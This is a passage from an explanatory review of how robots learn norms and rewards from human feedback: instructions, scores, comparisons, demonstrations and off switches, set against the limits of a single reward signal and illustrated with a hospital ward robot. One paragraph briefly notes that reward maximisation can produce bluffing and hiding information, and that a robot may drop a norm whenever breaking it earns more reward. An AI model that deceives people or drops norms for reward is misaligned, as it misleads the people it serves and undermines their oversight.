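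*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* continues the work in a grid world, but lets teachers say which rooms are acceptable to pass through instead of commenting on how to get through each one. This made the robot learn faster and perform better. A plausible explanation is that teachers only have to convey the norm, because a planner can work out the route. In a building of six rooms with ten cells each, six judgements about rooms could replace dozens of comments on single moves.

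The gain came from letting the teacher instruct and evaluate at the level at which the norm applies, not from adding a third channel. That level differs between norms. For example, the robot can learn from a judgement about Ms. Jones's whole room whether it may go in, but not that it has to announce itself first.

### Instructions the robot doesn't yet understand

The robot in the grid understood every instruction from the start. Najar and colleagues used a robot that could recognise a gesture as an instruction but had to learn from evaluation which action it stood for. A teacher could therefore use whatever gestures came naturally, as long as the robot's sensors could detect them.

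For example, the teacher points left and the robot, not knowing what this means, tries an action and gets a nod or a shake of the head. The robot uses this feedback to update both its policy for the current situation and its estimate of what the gesture means. After getting feedback in several situations where the teacher points left, the robot becomes confident that the gesture means "turn left". It can then act correctly on the first attempt in any new situation where the teacher points left. At each step, the robot follows either its own policy or the gesture, whichever favours one action more clearly.

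The researchers simulated two tasks, sorting objects and finding the way through a maze, with 1,000 training sessions each. With correct evaluation after every action, the sorting robot mastered its task within 503 steps in 99% of sessions. Adding unexplained instructions reduced this to 103 steps. In the maze, the figure fell from 393 steps to 39. The teacher also gave fewer signals, down from at most 563 to 159 for sorting and from 568 to 227 for the maze. Part of that reduction depended on the teacher seeing which gesture the robot already associated with each situation, which helped the teacher avoid repetition.

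These gains are much larger than the differences between mixtures in the coloured grid. They arise because instructions reduce how much the robot has to learn. Without instructions, it has to learn how good every action is in every situation, which takes 7,776 values in the largest version of the sorting task, with 864 situations and 9 actions. With nine gestures, it has to learn 81 values for what the gestures mean and 864 associations between situations and gestures, or 945 in total. The advantage shrinks if few situations call for the same action or if the teacher uses many gestures for one action.

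In this design the two channels depend on each other. The robot could learn nothing from gestures with no agreed meaning unless it had some kind of evaluation to interpret them by. The evaluation doesn't have to come from a person. Najar and colleagues also trained the robot with a prewritten reward function, which gave it a point for reaching the end of the maze and a small penalty for each step. With this reward function, adding instructions sometimes made learning worse. When the teacher gave instructions in only half of the maze's positions, the robot needed about 67,000 steps, compared with about 25,000 without any instructions. When the teacher gave them in a tenth of the positions, 219 of the 1,000 sessions never reached the required standard.

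The trouble came from positions with more than one best move. If north and east are equally good and the teacher points east, the reward function gives the robot no reason to prefer east, so it may settle on north and learn that the gesture means "north". It will then go north in other places where the teacher points east, even when north is wrong. In a simplified maze with a single best move at every position, the harm disappeared, and instructions helped more as the teacher gave more of them.

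Adding the teacher's evaluation solved the problem in the original maze, because the teacher could give negative feedback whenever the robot misread a gesture. But the simulated teacher marked every move off its preferred route as wrong, even when the move was just as good. The feedback corrected the misunderstanding by teaching the robot the teacher's habits. A nurse who scored a ward robot this way would teach it to avoid corridors she doesn't mind it using.

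Instruction also adds a second source of human error, and wrong instructions could make learning slower than with evaluation alone. With 10% of instructions wrong, both simulated robots still did better than with evaluation alone. With half of them wrong, the maze took 1,756 steps instead of 393, and sorting took 1,011 instead of 503.

### Tests with human teachers

Najar and colleagues repeated the sorting task with a physical robot and a human teacher, who was the paper's first author. In the harder version, training took an average of 31 minutes with instructions and 67 without, over four sessions each. The total number of teaching signals fell by 53%. This shows that the method can work with real cameras and gestures, but the teacher had helped design the robot and followed its rules exactly, giving feedback at every step, which a nurse would not do.

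Hsiung and colleagues used programs in place of human teachers and left tests with people to later work. They expect people to do better than the programs, because people choose when to instruct and when to evaluate, while the programs mixed the two at random. They may be right, since a well-timed instruction can make a lot of negative feedback unnecessary. But people also give late, inconsistent and mistaken feedback, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

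*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which people taught a learning program either by telling it what to do or by judging what it had done. Those who told it what to do gave more accurate advice, gave more of it in each episode and kept helping for longer. They also felt that the learner followed their advice better. The modelled teachers in the grid, by contrast, were equally reliable in both channels. If people's instructions are more accurate than their scores, the best mixture for a human teacher could contain more than 70% instruction.

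People sometimes mix the channels, too. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021) gives the example of a teacher who writes, "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!", which combines a description of what is valuable with an instruction. The researchers built three learners that estimate rewards from such messages and had people teach them live. All three learned, and the best one, which also accounted for what a teacher likely meant, came close to human performance. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide that a program can use mixed feedback from real people, although the lessons concerned the value of objects, not norms.

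A human teacher also has to guess what the robot has learned, whereas one of the modelled teachers in the grid had direct access to the robot's policy. A review by Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, describes studies in which people adjusted their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations as if the robot were learning from them, even though it was only acting out scripted behaviour. Such a teacher might stop instructing too early because the robot looks attentive. Only 20 of the 195 papers on interactive robot learning initially listed for the review met its criteria, which included a person interacting with a robot and influencing its behaviour.

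Two channels may also be fewer than people want. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included scores, corrections and demonstrations, but also facts about the surroundings and a deliberate choice to leave the robot alone. One person wanted to "provide a map with dirty area and furniture", which a robot that takes only instructions and scores could not use. Others would have added sensors to the robot or taken away some of the vases it kept hitting. None of the participants taught a robot that responded, so the study shows how people would like to help but not whether their help would work.

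Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a community should repeatedly judge how well a robot complies with the community's norms. A community would have little to judge in a grid where a colour is either prohibited or not. On a real ward, a room may be off limits only while a doctor is examining the patient, and a robot that stores one fixed number for each room can't learn that rule from any mixture of instructions and scores.

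## Whether a reward signal can express every norm

A robot could store a separate reward for every action in every situation it can tell apart, rather than one number per room. The reward for an action could then depend on whether a doctor is at the bedside. Researchers disagree about whether the nurse could express every norm this way, even if she could set each reward exactly as she liked.

### The case for a single number

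Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton formulated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the learner receives over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues go further and hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would have to recognise dirty utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage children to make less mess. They also give a real example, AlphaZero, a program that received no reward until the end of a game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences without a separate reward for good openings.

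By the same reasoning, a ward robot whose reward is the patients' wellbeing might learn on its own to announce its visits, but it would do so only as long as this increased its reward. Silver and colleagues themselves list bluffing and hiding information among the social skills that reward can produce. A community that wants a norm followed even when breaking it would otherwise earn more reward has to include the norm in the reward.

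Silver and colleagues think a single reward can express a wide range of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. On their view, people can supply this reward through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken sentence, so many teaching channels can feed one number. They add that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. This is easy for one fixed policy, because the robot can be given a point whenever it does what that policy prescribes, but norms often permit several policies.

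### Tasks that no step-by-step reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a halfway point within twenty". The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. The reward must be a Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, which depends on the current situation and action, and perhaps on the next situation, but not on anything earlier.

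"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, under each of its three definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

Suppose the ward robot visits Ms. Jones in room 1 and Mr. Brown in room 2. It can announce itself at each door by knocking (K) or by sounding a chime (C). The ward wants patients to get equal treatment, so the norm is to do the same in both rooms, whichever method the robot uses. Its choice at a door doesn't affect which room comes next. To express this norm, a reward signal must give both matching policies, KK and CC, a higher score than either mixed one, KC or CK.

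Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the expected numbers of visits to the two rooms, with later visits discounted. They are the same for every policy, because the robot's actions don't change its route. A policy that takes action $x$ in room 1 and $y$ in room 2 is therefore worth

$$V(xy)=d_1R(1,x)+d_2R(2,y).$$

Adding the values of the matching policies gives

$$V(KK)+V(CC)=d_1\big[R(1,K)+R(1,C)\big]+d_2\big[R(2,K)+R(2,C)\big].$$

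The mixed policies contain the same four rewards as the matching ones, so $V(KC)+V(CK)$ equals the matching policies' total. But if both matching policies scored higher than both mixed ones, their total would also be higher, which is a contradiction, so no such reward exists.

The nurse could try giving 3 for knocking and 1 for chiming in room 1, and the reverse in room 2. With one visit to each room, always knocking and always chiming each earn 4. But knocking in room 1 and chiming in room 2 earns 6, so this reward favors the mismatch.

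Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this norm, in which the learner has two actions and must take a different one in each of two situations. They show that no reward signal can express this task, whatever the discount factor, even if the designer can choose how actions lead from one situation to the next. The more general reason is that a reward maximiser can always reach a best policy by changing its action in one situation at a time, improving with each change. Acceptable policies therefore have to be linked by such single changes. KK and CC differ in both rooms, so every route between them passes through a mixed policy.

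### A procedure for finding a reward

Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The designer supplies a list of acceptable policies and a model of the environment. For each acceptable policy, and each unacceptable one that differs from it in a single situation, the procedure calculates how often the learner would take each action in each situation. Multiplying these frequencies by the unknown rewards gives the policy's value. The procedure then looks for rewards that make all the acceptable policies equally good and better than these unacceptable ones by the largest possible margin.

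In the two-room example, suppose KK and CC both score $v$. The two mixed policies' scores then add up to $2v$, so at least one of them scores $v$ or more. The margin therefore can't be positive, and the program finds no suitable reward.

Some norms can be expressed by a reward only if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. One example is "announce yourself in at least one of the two rooms", which rules out only complete silence. By the same arithmetic, no reward makes the other three policies equal and silence worse. A reward of one point per announcement puts all three above silence, but it also puts two announcements above one. A robot maximising that reward would always announce itself in both rooms, although the norm requires only one announcement.

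In small simulated worlds, typically with four situations and three actions, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time. Under nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their norms at random, so these results don't show how often a hospital's norms would lack a suitable reward. A more practical result is a proof that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A nurse who found suitable reward values for one ward might therefore have to find new ones for the next.

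### Giving the robot a memory

The contradiction disappears if the robot remembers what it did at the first door. "Room 2 after a knock" and "room 2 after a chime" then count as different situations. The nurse can give one point for a matching announcement in room 2 and nothing for a mismatch, so both matching policies earn 1 and both mixed ones earn 0.

Someone still has to decide what the robot should remember. To follow this norm, it only has to remember its first choice, but a designer who doesn't know the norm in advance can't tell that. Remembering everything soon becomes impractical, because two options at each of 20 doors make about a million possible histories. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason for studying rewards without memory.

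Reward models for chatbots already have some of the memory they need, because they usually score a complete answer and can reward consistency within it. But if the reward model scores each conversation separately and training maximises the average, the scores add up across conversations just as they did across rooms. The norm "treat two users with the same problem alike, whichever treatment you choose" then leads to the same contradiction, unless the developers score the two conversations together.

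### When one reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward suffices. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the learner observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

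- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee that one number, $u(h)$, can measure the worth of each history $h$. The reward for a new event $t$ can then simply be the change in worth,

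$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h),$$

where $h\cdot t$ is the history with the new event added. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a reward without memory, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Placing the same event before two histories may shrink or remove the difference in their worth, by a factor that depends only on the event, but may not reverse it. The two-room norm breaks this condition. After a knock in room 1, knocking in room 2 is better than chiming, and after a chime it is worse.

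A reward that takes the whole history into account can express a norm that breaks only the fifth condition, but not one that breaks any of the first four.

A limit on an average is one example. Suppose the robot may wake at most one patient a night on average. A fast route earns 8 and wakes two patients, while a slow one earns 5 and wakes nobody. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each night whether the robot must take the slow route or may use the route it has chosen. If it has chosen the fast route, it wakes one patient a night on average, which is within the limit, and earns an average of 6.5, compared with 5 if it has chosen the slow route. Choosing the fast route is now better, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar but more abstract case. If the ward's staff objected to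 every waking instead of limiting the average, a penalty of 2 per patient would express the norm.

Completeness fails when people refuse to compare two values, such as justice and mercy, an example Bowling and colleagues mention. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity. Even if reading a patient's chart aloud is worse than any delay, continuity implies that some tiny risk of it would be acceptable in exchange for a faster delivery. Some people would reject that trade on principle. But a robot that put avoiding the slightest risk above everything else could hardly speak on the ward at all, so a very large penalty may be closer to what most people mean by a prohibition.

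People's choices also often break the rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it helps less when a robot has to learn the goal from people's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats the truth of the hypothesis as depending on what one means by "goals and purposes".

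### Keeping several rewards apart

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that a learner should receive a separate reward for each objective. Part of their argument concerns weighted sums. Suppose the robot has three ways of doing its round. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for privacy, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for privacy, and the third scores 4 for each. The nurse might well want the third. If speed has weight $w$ and privacy $1-w$, the first two score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ overall, and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The third always scores 4, so no choice of weights selects it.

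A different single number, such as the lower of the two totals, would select the compromise, although the robot would have to track both totals to calculate that number. The example is therefore evidence against fixed weights, but not against using a single number at all. The robot could also average 5 on each objective by alternating between the extremes, but patients whose privacy it ignored every other day might not accept that as a compromise.

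Two rewards can express even the two-room norm without memory. The first gives +1 for knocking in room 1 and −1 for knocking in room 2, the second gives the opposite, and neither total may fall below zero on any errand. Both matching policies score 0 on each reward, while each mixed policy scores −1 on one of them. Adding the two rewards would give every policy 0, so the sum could not distinguish the policies that follow the norm from those that break it. This fits Miura's (2022) result that several Markov rewards can express strictly more than a single one can. Bowling and colleagues, who report that result, point out that gaining this expressiveness means violating at least one of their conditions.

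Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping rewards separate. In the earlier example, the ward robot lost 4 points for barging in and 1 for waiting at the door. If an emergency raises the penalty for waiting to 6, barging in becomes the better choice. A robot that has learned about delay and privacy separately can adjust immediately by changing one weight, but a robot that has seen only the totals has to learn again. Separate rewards also let people see which trade-off led to a bad decision, and they can help a system recognise a trade-off it has never faced. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and the system could ask a person or shut down safely instead of guessing how to weigh the bird against production. These are sensible design arguments, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh the objectives.

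More recently, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons. It then trains a population of policies, each weighting the teachers differently, and people pick the one they prefer. In simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer, it balanced competing objectives better than the existing methods it was tested against. But each policy still maximises a weighted sum, so the method could miss a compromise like the 4-and-4 round.

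In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object to any design that merges norms and goals into a single target, even one with several dimensions. In their design, one module uses explicit reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible, another pursues the goal within those limits, and a guard enforces them. An adviser teaches the system by naming what it did wrong, the reason and what it should have done. "You should have knocked, because you knocked for Ms. Jones" would fit this format. The design is mostly conceptual so far, with two proof-of-concept programs, and the researchers leave a fuller empirical evaluation to future work.

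### What this means for teaching channels

The limit that Abel and colleagues proved comes from how a robot stores a goal, so it applies however a person conveys that goal. The grid-world learner built by Hsiung and colleagues merges instructions and scores into one reward per colour. Even if its teacher explained the two-room norm and scored every errand, the robot could not represent the norm. Any method that merges several channels into one memoryless reward has the same problem.

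A single channel can teach the norm if the robot evaluates complete errands. Four comparisons, one for each pairing of a matching errand with a mixed one, would cover the two-room norm completely. The proof is therefore a reason to change what the robot stores, but it does not by itself show that the robot needs a second channel. The case for a second channel is stronger where a suitable reward exists but other rewards fit the same feedback equally well.

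## What each channel reveals about the teacher's goal

A reward function is identifiable if the available feedback can rule out every other reward function. Watching good conduct is never enough for this, because a reward function that gives zero for everything makes every action equally good and so fits any conduct. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers on the method, characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Later researchers have asked how far each channel narrows that set, and whether a second channel narrows it further.

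Suppose the ward robot has to reach the pharmacy and loses 1 point for each white cell of floor it crosses. Some cells are grey, and their value, $g$, is unknown to the robot. The short route crosses three white cells and one grey one, so it is worth $-3+g$. A detour crosses six white cells, so it is worth $-6$. (Both routes end at the pharmacy, so the reward for arriving cancels out.) The nurse demonstrates the detour. If she took the better route, this puts an upper limit on $g$, as with the red cell in the coloured grid: $-6\ge -3+g$, so $g\le -3$.

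The robot can now infer that a grey cell is at least three times as bad as a white one, but it can't distinguish −4 from −400. If someone blocks the detour and the only other way round takes twelve white cells, the robot should cross the grey cell at −4 but go round at −400.

A comparison can supply the missing limit. The nurse sees the short way and a twelve-cell route on a screen and prefers the short way. Then $-3+g\ge -12$, so $g\ge -9$, and $g$ lies between −9 and −3. Her demonstration could not have shown this, because both routes are worse than the detour she took, and a demonstration doesn't rank the routes the teacher rejects.

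But a demonstration in a second layout can teach the robot the same bound as the comparison, without a second channel. Suppose that on another floor the only alternative to the short route is the twelve-cell detour, and the nurse walks straight across the grey cell. This choice again implies $-3+g\ge -12$, so $g\ge -9$. A demonstration on a third floor, with a nine-cell detour, would show whether $g$ is above or below −6.

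### Feedback as a choice among options

In each case the nurse chose one option over others, and the robot worked out which values of $g$ would make her choice the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many other kinds of feedback fit the same pattern. To interpret a piece of feedback, a designer needs the set of options $C$ that the person chose from, and a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The model then assumes that a person picks option $c$ with probability

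$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}},$$

or $P(c)\propto e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}$ for short, where $r$ is the reward of the behaviour. An option becomes more likely as its reward rises, and $\beta$ determines how strongly.

If a grey cell is really worth −5, the short way is worth −8 and the detour is 2 points better. With $\beta=0$, the nurse picks at random. With $\beta=1$ and two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, so she takes the detour 88% of the time. With $\beta=3$, she takes it 99.8% of the time. In the limit of large $\beta$, she always picks the best option, so each choice gives the robot a firm inequality like the ones above. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worst option.

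With a finite $\beta$, the robot gets odds instead of firm limits. Suppose it thinks −5 and −1 are equally likely values for grey. If the value were −1, the short way would be 2 points better than the detour, and with $\beta=1$ the nurse would take the detour only 12% of the time. Seeing her take it shifts the odds to about 7.4 to 1 in favour of −5. With $\beta=0.5$, the same choice shifts the odds only to 2.7 to 1, and with $\beta=0$ the robot learns nothing.

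Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for a good enough option. Suppose a designer knows only how far this person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions that match this shortfall, the formula gives the one that requires the fewest other assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. For the nurse, $\beta=1$ means losing about 0.24 points per choice between the two routes, on average.

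The options and groundings differ from channel to channel:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on the screen | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the nurse could have taken | The route itself |
| Correction by hand | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
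| Instruction | Every sentence she might have used | Any route that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Praise or scolding | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

The last row is based on the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people score a learner against their expectations. The robot can therefore infer from a scolding that the nurse had something better in mind, but not what it was.

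Treating an instruction as the nurse's choice among those she could have given stops the robot from taking it too literally. The robot could obey "Don't go through the isolation unit" by standing in a cupboard all day. But if the nurse had wanted it to stand still, she could have said so, and her choice of a different instruction is evidence that she wanted something else.

People can also reveal their preferences without meaning to teach anything. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a carpet in perfect condition beside a paved path. A robot can infer from the carpet's condition that people have been avoiding it, even if it never saw them do so. This partly solves the problem that prohibitions leave no visible conduct to learn from, but only for prohibitions whose violation would leave a mark. A robot could not infer from the state of a hospital ward that people avoid reading charts aloud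 there, because reading them aloud would leave no trace.

This approach is risky because the designer has to guess which options the teacher had in mind during a demonstration, whereas a comparison shows them on the screen. If the nurse took the detour because she didn't know about the short way, the robot's conclusion that $g\le -3$ is unfounded.

### The choice of channel as evidence

If a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, the nurse also chooses which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and treat it as further evidence about the reward.

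Now suppose that reaching the pharmacy is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. The robot is about to cross two white cells and two grey ones, a route worth $8+2g$. The nurse could push it onto a path with three white cells and one grey, worth $7+g$, but she switches it off instead. If the robot considers only the off switch, it compares stopping with carrying on and concludes that $8+2g\le 0$, so $g\le -4$. If it also considers the push she didn't give, it can conclude that $7+g\le 0$, so $g\le -7$.

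If she had pushed it instead, the push alone would have shown only that a grey cell is no better than a white one. Her decision not to use the switch would also have shown that $7+g\ge 0$, so $g\ge -7$.

Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in a grid containing lava. When every correction led through the lava, switching the robot off made it more certain that lava was bad. When a correction could avoid the lava, the robot inferred from the person's decision not to switch it off that reaching the goal was important. A robot that took the person's choice of channel into account performed better in new grids than one that didn't, and its advantage grew as the simulated person chose between channels more carefully.

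The same inference can mislead the robot if the person's choice of channel had nothing to do with the goal. A nurse might press the off switch because it was nearer than the robot's arm. If a grey cell is actually worth −5, pushing the arm would have been the better choice, but the robot would rule out −5 because she didn't push. In the simulations, the robot ended up with badly wrong beliefs when it assumed a deliberate choice and the person had picked a channel at random. When the person chose with at least moderate care, the robot could misjudge how much care with little effect on its beliefs. Jeon and colleagues advise against assuming a deliberate choice for people who choose their channel poorly.

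Human teachers' choice between instructing and evaluating probably carries some information about their goal, but it also depends partly on the robot's progress and their trust in it. The formula for the meta-choice assumes instead that people pick whichever channel leads to the best behaviour. A robot would need a different model to learn from a nurse who switched to scoring because she had begun to trust it.

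### Few answers and unlimited answers

Because every channel uses the same formula, a robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, as long as the pieces of feedback are independent of one another given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A reward function written by hand worked in two training layouts, but many of the sets consistent with it brought the arm too close to the table or the person in other layouts. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining set gave the right path in all four layouts. The example shows that the channels can work together, but not that more than one was necessary, because the researchers didn't try the same number of answers through one channel.

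A separate simulation compared the channels on eight grids, four for teaching and four for testing. Over ten rounds, an algorithm chose the most informative question to ask. Demonstrations taught the robot a lot at first but soon added little. Comparisons took longer but taught it more in the end. Using both led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. It worked best to begin with demonstrations and then use comparisons for fine-tuning.

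In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine how much each channel can convey in principle. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the colours of the cells, and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Each piece of feedback then rules out some weights, and they measure what share of the possible weights is left.

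With five randomly drawn answers in a small grid with two features, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration narrows them more because it implies a set of inequalities, while a comparison, correction or stop implies only one. When the nurse takes her detour, she passes over every other route and, at each cell along the way, every other move.

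Demonstrations stayed ahead of comparisons for every number of answers up to 20, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 to 20. Comparisons did relatively better in the simulation by Jeon and colleagues, probably because an algorithm chose each question there instead of drawing it at random.

With unlimited answers the order changes, and comparisons narrow down the weights most. A perfect demonstration only compares the best route with other routes from the same starting point. A complete set of comparisons includes all of these and also ranks routes that nobody would demonstrate, as in the choice between the grey cell and twelve white ones. Corrections, too, only compare paths with the same starting point, and a stop only compares continuing with halting along a single path.

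So comparisons can never do worse than the other three channels in this ideal setting. To prove that they do strictly better, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one ranking doesn't already follow from the other channel's feedback. That is plausible in most buildings, but in a very simple one all the channels could do equally well.

### What one building leaves open

Even unlimited comparisons can leave the goal ambiguous if they all come from one environment. Suppose every patient's bedroom on the ward has a carpet, and nothing else does. The nurse keeps the robot out of the bedrooms. The robot can learn that a carpeted bedroom cell is worth −5, but it can't tell whether the penalty comes from the carpet or the bedroom. Every path crosses as many carpeted cells as bedroom cells, so the two values always appear as a sum. If the robot moves to a ward with a carpeted corridor and bare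 bedroom floors, it may avoid the corridor and enter the bedrooms.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two paths in a second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of such differences from the first environment can produce. Then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. They also sampled 200 small layouts with two kinds of cell and used every optimal demonstration in each. The demonstrations narrowed the weights to a small range in some layouts but still left a wide range in others.

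The theorem covers only feedback that amounts to preferring one possible path over another. A nurse could instead tell the robot, "It's the patients I'm worried about, not the carpet." The robot could learn from this what no comparison of paths on that ward could teach it, but only if it can connect her words directly to the features she means. The grounding in the table above would lose this information, because it turns a sentence into the set of paths that fit it, and on this ward the paths that avoid carpets are the same ones that avoid bedrooms.

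### Teaching in several grids

Larian and colleagues tested teaching across environments in two kinds of simulated world, with 50 grids of each. The simpler grids were six cells by six and had the same reward weights but different layouts. In the other kind, a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. Standing in lava had a weight of −8 and standing beside it −2, with smaller penalties for each step and for distance from the goal.

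The researchers tested the robot on the 20% of grids they had kept out of the teaching. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, generating new grids and feedback each time. They measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot loses by following its learned reward instead of the correct one.

One teacher picked its feedback with an algorithm. The algorithm first looked for a few grids that together offered the widest range of inequalities, then chose the most informative answers within those grids. The other teacher gave the same number of answers, drawn at random from all the training grids.

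When the algorithm chose the feedback, each channel on its own led to zero regret on the unseen simple grids and almost none on the unseen lava grids. Randomly drawn feedback left some regret in every case. Adding a second channel to demonstrations also brought regret close to zero, but single channels had already done this with well-chosen feedback, so a mixture had almost no room to improve on them. Emergency stops may be an exception. In a set of maps covering 50 lava grids, stops left an average regret of 0.188, while demonstrations, comparisons and corrections left none.

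The random teacher used slightly more grids than the algorithm, averaging 5.2 compared with 4.3 for demonstrations in the simple world. So variety helps only if the situations differ in the right respects. But this test can't separate the effect of choosing better grids from the effect of choosing better answers within them, because the algorithm did both. The algorithm also knew the correct reward in advance. That is reasonable for an expert teacher, but a designer can't use the algorithm to find informative situations when nobody can write the reward down.

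In the lava world, stops did better than comparisons when the teacher drew its feedback at random, although they are the weaker channel in theory. Most random pairs of paths touch about the same amount of lava, so the robot learns little about the largest penalty from a choice between them. Stops, however, tended to come just before the robot entered the lava. Similarly, a nurse who grabs a hospital robot as it is about to roll into an isolation room teaches it about the case that matters, but she could compare dozens of random corridor trips without any of them involving an isolation room.

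These results weaken the strong version of the claim that one channel is not enough. In the ideal limit, comparisons alone reveal at least as much about the teacher's goal as demonstrations, corrections or stops, so adding any of those three can't resolve anything that comparisons leave uncertain. Mixing channels can make teaching more efficient, for example when a few demonstrations at the start replace many comparisons. If the robot will later work in other buildings, teaching it in a second, well-chosen building may help more than adding a second channel in the first building.

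### Actions with uncertain results

In both simulated worlds, a move always has the same result in a given situation. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow for chance and drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Instead, the reward can be any function of the situation, the action and the situation that follows. They work out which differences between rewards each channel could never reveal, even with unlimited data.

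Some of these differences are harmless. Suppose a designer gives the robot 5 extra points for entering the lift lobby and takes them back when it leaves. Every route through the lobby earns the same total as before, so the best route stays the same. With discounting, the general form of this change is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\Phi$ gives the size of the deposit in each situation. Demonstrations can't distinguish $R$ from $R'$, but a robot that only wants to find the best policy doesn't need to. Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment most of the channels they study are sufficient for that purpose.

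Other differences become dangerous when the robot moves to a new setting. Suppose that by day, the patient is asleep half the time when the robot enters a room. Waking a patient is worth −8 and visiting one who is already awake is worth +2, for an average of −3. Waiting outside is worth −5, so the nurse goes in. Her demonstrations fit equally well with a reward of −3 for entering whether or not the patient is asleep. On the night shift, nine patients in ten are asleep. Entering is now worth −7 on average, so the robot should wait. But if it has learned −3 for both cases, it will go in and wake them.

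Skalse and colleagues prove that feedback that depends only on average reward over possible outcomes, as demonstrations do, can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the chances of those outcomes differ in a new environment. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparing a visit that woke someone with a visit that didn't would separate the two cases, while more demonstrations on the day shift would not. Adding comparisons as a second channel therefore removes the ambiguity here, but comparisons alone would also remove it.

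Even error-free comparisons show only the order of the options. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 if the patient sleeps through it and 0 if the patient wakes, and a slow route that never wakes anyone is worth something in between. The nurse always ranks a fast trip with a sleeping patient first, a slow trip second, and a fast trip that wakes the patient last. If patients sleep through 60% of fast trips, the fast route is worth 6 on average. The robot should take it if the slow route is worth 5, but not if the slow route is worth 9. The nurse's ranking is the same in both cases, so the robot can't learn from it which route to take, however often she repeats it.

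The robot can learn more from a nurse who sometimes makes mistakes than from one who never does, because her error rate shows how far apart two trips are in value. With $\beta=1$, she prefers the quiet fast trip to the slow one 73% of the time if the slow one is worth 9, and 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on people's errors following exactly this formula, and on having enough data to measure the error rate for every pair.

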